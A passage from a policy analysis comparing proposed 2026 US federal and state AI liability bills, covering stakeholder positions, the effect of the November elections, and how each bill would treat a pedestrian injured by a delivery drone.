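Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the nearly 300-page Trump America AI Act as a discussion draft in March 2026. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the draft would let victims sue developers for negligence, strict liability or breach of warranty, and claim for financial, reputational and psychological harm as well as physical injury. Victims would not have to propose a safer design if the existing one was "manifestly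 unreasonable". The draft therefore moves AI towards product liability rather than strict liability in the narrow sense.

The draft preserves any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", so ordinary negligence and product liability claims under state law would survive. A state law written specifically to make AI developers strictly liable is not generally applicable, so this clause would probably not protect it. Some parts of the draft override conflicting state laws, and developers would surely argue that a stricter state liability rule conflicts with them. Two years after enactment, the draft would also repeal Section 230, which shields websites from many claims over what their users post.

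In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also as a discussion draft. For three years it would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

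On an ordinary reading, a negligence claim would survive this draft too, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI. State strict liability laws are less certain to survive. The ARCH Act declares that developing and training a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which sounds much like regulating development. Rhode Island's bill makes the developer pay for what a model does once someone uses it, so the state could argue that the bill concerns use. A court could still object that any law aimed at developers influences how they build their models.

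The June draft offers victims little in exchange. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists civil penalties and injunctions for companies that break the draft's safety rules, but neither compensates an injured person. Trahan's CLAIM Act could fill that gap, but she released it separately four months later. Passing the June draft alone might also end the protection in SB 3444 without replacing it with another liability rule.

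The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI soon said that the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. In September, Obernolte and Trahan introduced only one part of it as a bill, on independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That month senators were also negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

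### Companies, trial lawyers, insurers and safety groups

OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is the clearest position any major developer has taken on these liability proposals. The company also says it wants federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but that phrase leaves its position on liability unclear. Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft federal bill in October. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the government act against advanced models only in cases of imminent, catastrophic risk. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* gives the threshold as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The threshold indicates when Anthropic thinks the government should be able to stop a model, but doesn't show who it thinks should pay for the harm if the government acts too late.

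Linda Lipsen, who heads the trial lawyers' national association, endorsed the AI LEAD Act because it would let victims go before "a judge and jury, just as they can with any other product", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has sued several AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can cover much of what is needed. Both have a financial interest in lawsuits, but Clarkson's view is some evidence against the claim that current law leaves victims helpless.

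Dozens of insurers have sought permission to exclude AI from their policies. If the CLAIM Act passed while those exclusions spread, developers would owe more in damages and might have less insurance to pay them, so the act would work best against the richest companies.

Safety groups broadly favour liability and oppose federal override. The Future of Life Institute wants strict liability for catastrophes because proving a defect is a "significant hurdle" for victims. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override in the June draft a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but objected to the override.

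### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, will then be in the majority. Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairmanship, but his co-sponsor's party will decide what reaches the Senate floor. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, who is in line to lead it, published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks on the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

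President Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. The Hawley and Murphy bill probably has the better chance of becoming law, because it has a Republican sponsor and excuses developers that take reasonable precautions. Bessent's remarks about creators being liable would make it awkward for the administration to oppose the CLAIM Act on principle, but he was defending existing law, which mostly requires fault or a defect.

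A federal override of state law also looks less likely without concessions to the Democrats who rejected the June draft. Until Congress passes one, states can adopt strict liability or follow Illinois's example and limit developers' liability.

### The drone accident

Only the CLAIM Act has a realistic chance of getting the pedestrian any money.

| Proposal | Effect on the pedestrian's claim |
|---|---|
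| CLAIM Act | The developer owes €400,000 if its software counts as an AI agent and the pedestrian need not prove that the drone flew wrongly |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | None, because the drone did not hack anything |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None, because one injury is not a critical harm |
| RISE Act | None, because no licensed professional used the system |
| Trump America AI Act | A new federal claim, which fails without proof of carelessness or a defect |
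| Great American AI Act | None, because existing claims survive but still fail |

If the CLAIM Act does require wrongful conduct, the pedestrian would face the same comparison with a human pilot as under the Rhode Island and New York bills. The act targets developers, so if this developer were bankrupt, the pedestrian would still have to prove that the delivery company was careless.
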